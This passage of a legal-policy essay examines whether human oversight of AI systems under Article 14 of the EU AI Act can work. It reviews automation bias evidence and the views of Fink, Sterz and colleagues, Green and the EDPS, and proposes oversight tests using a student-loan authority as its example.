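The most obvious way to implement Article 14(4)(b) is to warn overseers about automation bias, but none of these experiments compared overseers who had received a warning with overseers who had not. The nearest evidence concerns error rates. In an earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and were told that it was right 68 per cent of the time. They changed their minds in only a minority of cases. Knowing the accuracy rate may have made them cautious, or they may have kept to their predictions because they had made them first, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Still, a specific error rate is more useful to an overseer than a general reminder to be careful, which does not indicate when to doubt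 the system.

Warning overseers about automation bias can also make them overturn too many correct outputs. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. If overseers who have been warned catch five of its ten errors but overturn eight of its correct outputs, the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to thirteen. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that the Act encourages providers to design for such overcorrection, which harms deployers and the people they decide about. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He proposes that decision-makers commit in advance to deferring to the AI. This would work only if the system outperforms its overseers in hard cases, and it would be dangerous where the system shares their prejudices.

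The case for training is stronger, since an overseer who knows what a score means can at least recognise some errors. But in the trial in Pakistan, doctors were still susceptible to automation bias after twenty hours of general AI literacy training. Training on a particular system's known mistakes might work better, but the trial did not test that.

Changing the order of work has the best experimental support, and a provider could build it into the software by hiding the score until the overseer has entered a judgment. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that this protects the first judgment but not the final one, because people abandon correct answers once they see that the machine's answer differs. Agudo and colleagues therefore propose that a person decide first, that the AI's output serve as a second opinion, and that another person or a committee resolve any conflict. At the student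 loan authority, the caseworker would have to read every file before looking at its score, which takes far more than the two minutes available.

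## Whether human oversight can work: Fink, the optimists and the sceptics

People who have judged a case correctly often give up their answer when a machine gives a different one. This is a problem for a law that relies on people to catch the machine's mistakes. Fink responds by asking which tasks overseers should have in the first place. Other scholars think overseers can be effective under the right conditions, while sceptics would stop treating them as the main protection.

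### Fink's case for choosing the task first

In the podcast that Leiden University summarises, Fink distinguishes output-oriented, process-oriented and accountability-oriented roles. On the most natural reading of these labels, an overseer in an output-oriented role tries to improve the result, as when the caseworker at the student loan authority notices that the system has misread an address. In a process-oriented role, he makes sure the authority treats the student fairly while making its decision, for example by hearing her side. In an accountability-oriented role, he answers for the decision afterwards.

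Fink argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match tasks that people perform well. She thinks people are not good at checking the accuracy of outputs, but can provide the procedural safeguards (the "ear") that those affected are entitled to.

This position is compatible with most of the experimental evidence, because the experiments on automation bias tested only whether people reach the right answer. A caseworker who misses half of the wrong scores can still listen while the student explains that she rents from her aunt. Setting the goal of oversight beforehand also makes it harder for an authority to invent a different one later. An authority that assigned its caseworker to hear objections could not claim, after a scandal, that he had verified every score.

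Fink's argument best fits decisions by public authorities, which are the decisions she studies. Article 14(2) already makes reducing risk the goal of oversight, and a deployer cannot drop that goal just because people are bad at checking outputs. A sympathetic listener also does not help a patient whose insulin pump is delivering the wrong dose.

Besides warning against setting the human up for failure, Fink cautions against using the human in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards. She says the human should not be the only thing between a great decision and a complete disaster. A provider might relax safeguards by leaving a known bias in its CV-ranking software, for instance, because a recruiter will look at the rankings anyway.

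### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is the work of Sarah Sterz of Saarland University and six colleagues from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person must have in order to do it. Their answer consists of four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does a comment that the organisation ignores.
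- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who has barely slept may lack self-control, as may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites high rankings for people of colour fails this condition.

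On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The account also explains why it is unfair to blame a powerless caseworker, since someone without causal power over an outcome is not responsible for it.

Causal power largely corresponds to what Fink calls authority, and epistemic access to what she calls comprehension. Working conditions count as causes in the scheme. Time pressure, for example, reduces epistemic access. Article 14 has hardly any equivalent to intentions, although they matter in practice. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings has conflicting roles if fairness would mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Assigning oversight to somebody else could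 avoid the conflict.

Sterz and colleagues are only conditionally optimistic. They call the research results mixed, but point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors and to designs that help people do so. They warn against either dismissing oversight or writing it into law before it is clear what would make it effective.

But their definition cannot show how often oversight works. They hold that overseers have enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so whenever an overseer misses an error, one could say the access was insufficient. The conditions help locate a fault, but only evidence about real overseers can show how common such faults are.

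### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some emphasise officials' discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that the policies share two flaws.

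The first is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States did depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Having the authority to depart from the scores did not improve these judges' decisions. Understanding the algorithm does not reliably help either, because some studies found that explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

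Green traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

The second flaw is that oversight policies make faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, it raises all the concerns about accuracy and due process that troubled the court.

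Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. Because the chief and the vendors chose to introduce the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

Part of the argument would hold even if human overseers were excellent. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a reliable human check would only make it harder for them to argue that the police should not have the system at all.

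Green does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised. He would replace human oversight as the central protection with "institutional oversight", which an agency must complete before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions:

1. The agency checks whether the use crosses a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights. If it does, no amount of oversight can save it.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people decide alone. If the reverse is true, the algorithm can do most of the work. In mixed cases people decide alone unless research shows that adding the algorithm improves their decisions.
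3. It obtains experimental evidence on how people work with the algorithm, first from laypeople and then from practitioners, and plans how to monitor them after adoption.
4. It publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

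Under Green's proposal, the student loan authority would therefore have to show that caseworkers choose inspections better with the scores than without them before it inspected any homes. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the authority to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, but not to run an experiment or hold a public vote. One weakness of Green's proposal is that an elected council might approve a tool aimed at an unpopular minority. The proposal also does little for applicants to a private employer.

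### The official list of mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own bodies handle personal data, has since taken up much of this criticism. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) identifies twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, seven the interaction between people and systems, and three the behaviour of the people. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 14 requires.

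One assumption is that oversight can make up for a system's defects. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many had too little time or understanding to challenge it. Another assumption is that explanations help. In an experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately after seeing wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

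The EDPS also rejects the assumption that overseers will have fitting intentions, a term it takes from Sterz and colleagues. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff could in theory override the results, but management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In a European Commission study with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

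The EDPS nevertheless keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several. It adopts the four conditions to guide how the work is organised, and takes Green's idea of public evaluation and approval before deployment. This combination makes sense because the conditions help an organisation run oversight well, whereas prior approval deals with systems that nobody should run, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, which the EDPS would reject outright.

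### Whether people catch enough errors

The optimists and the sceptics disagree less about the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and expects research to bring some improvement. Green and Sterz et al. both cite the study of child-welfare screening in which staff overrode many erroneous scores. They differ over what to assume when nobody has tested a particular arrangement. Green would presume that oversight fails until the agency proves otherwise. That seems right for decisions about benefits or liberty, because the agency can run the test and the person affected cannot.

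But Bainbridge's irony has less force when the overseer has information the system lacks. The caseworker may predict fraud less accurately than the system across 10,000 borrowers and still correct its mistake about one student, because he has her tenancy agreement. Green would answer that people weigh such information badly once an algorithm has drawn their attention to risk. An authority could reduce that problem by asking the caseworker a narrow factual question, such as whether the student pays rent, instead of whether he agrees with the score.

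Sterz and colleagues describe another way of dividing the work, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice to the proposed set made the joint decisions more accurate. However, nobody reviews the cases in which the system proposes a single answer that is wrong.

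### What a hearing is worth if outcomes stay the same

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions. He accepts that justice to individuals requires human judgment where a decision depends on ethics and context. But he is wary of a right to human review after a decision, because people have to request it once the harm has happened, and many lack the means or do not know that they can.

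Fink's "ear" has a different justification. A student whom the state suspects of fraud is entitled to answer the accusation, even if her answer doesn't change the authority's overall error rate. A hearing can also reveal errors, because she knows things about her lease that no database contains. The EDPS recommends appeal mechanisms and feedback channels partly because people affected by a system see faults that developers and auditors miss.

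A hearing is worth little, though, if the listener cannot change the decision. The caseworker who hears the student out but must still send the inspectors is in the position Fink warns against. So even a process-oriented role requires the authority to act on what the student says. Many students will never come forward, so hearings cannot replace efforts to find errors in their files.

### Whether anyone can test compliance

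Langer and colleagues, two of whom also helped formulate the four conditions, describe two broad ways for a regulator to assess whether oversight is effective. An auditor can use a checklist to establish whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override the ones they should.

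The checklist is cheap, but the caseworker with 240 files a day might pass it. An experiment measures what Article 14(1) requires, but it costs much more because it needs specialists and often several studies. Its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

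Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Random experiments on deployers with perfect paperwork would catch some of these errors.

Planting known errors may be a cheaper way to test oversight. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which shows X-ray screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells them whether they spotted each one. The student loan authority could plant 50 faulty profiles among a month's files and keep those names from the inspectors. If the caseworker caught 20, his detection rate would be 40 per cent. The authority would also have to count the sound profiles he rejected, and the planted faults would need to resemble real ones. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that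 oversight is necessary but prone to becoming an illusion of control. It also proposes stress tests, built around incentives.

A harmonised standard, a European technical standard that supports EU legislation, could settle which tests count. In April 2025 Langer and colleagues listed two documents as still in development, a trustworthiness framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international document ISO/IEC 42105. The European standard on oversight was still a draft in January 2026. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Even a finished standard would create only a presumption of compliance, as Sterz and colleagues point out, so a court could still find the oversight ineffective.

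### Why Fink ties oversight to the duty to give reasons

Tests of this kind show how overseers perform over many cases, but the student wants to know why the authority suspects her. EU law already requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions without being asked. Fink's 2021 op-ed grounds this duty in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the Court of Justice in *Elf Aquitaine*, the reasons must allow a court to review the decision. They must also tell the person concerned enough to see whether the decision may contain an error and to challenge it.

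Fink argued that automation bias makes human oversight harder, and so does opacity, because even the designers of some systems cannot tell which variables determined the result. The Commission's proposal required systems to be transparent to the organisations using them, but the people affected only had to be told that an AI system was in use. Fink wanted the Act to confirm that the right to a reasoned decision applied. She also wanted it to clarify how detailed the reasons must be and what that requires of a system's design, rather than leave these questions to litigation.

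The adopted Act does this in part. Article 86, as Fink quotes it on Verfassungsblog, requires deployers to give those affected "meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the duty to give reasons, this requirement is not limited to public authorities. But "meaningful" is about as open to interpretation as "effective", so courts will probably have to decide how much detail deployers must give.

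In 2025 Fink argued that Article 86 might also bring the procedural side of decisions based on an AI system's output within EU law, and so under the Charter. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, and the Court of Justice looks for a specific EU rule that governs the activity in question. The authority's use of the student loan system clearly qualifies, because the AI Act regulates it directly. It is less certain that the repayment demand qualifies, because the Act contains few rules about decisions based on an output, but Article 86 is one of them.

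If so, the authority would have to meet EU standards on giving reasons and hearing the student, and offer her an effective remedy, even where national law requires less. Whether the home inspection violated her privacy or discriminated against her would probably remain a matter for national law. Fink calls the step from Article 86 speculation. A court could reject it by reading the article as only a duty to explain, because the Charter does not apply to aspects of a situation that EU provisions leave unregulated.

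This is why Fink treats oversight and reason-giving together. Article 14 does not entitle the student to hear from the caseworker, but a duty to give reasons obliges the authority to give her reasons that a court can examine. The authority can hardly do that honestly unless somebody understood the score and considered her documents. The "human explainers" Fink proposed in 2025 would do this work, which suits people better than guessing which of 240 scores is wrong.

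Her most recent statement is more open-ended. In *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State*, which concludes a symposium of fourteen contributions, Fink and Morozova (2026) trace where automation displaces people, both in the administration and among the citizens who deal with it. They ask whether the law can adapt tools built for encounters between humans or needs new ones.
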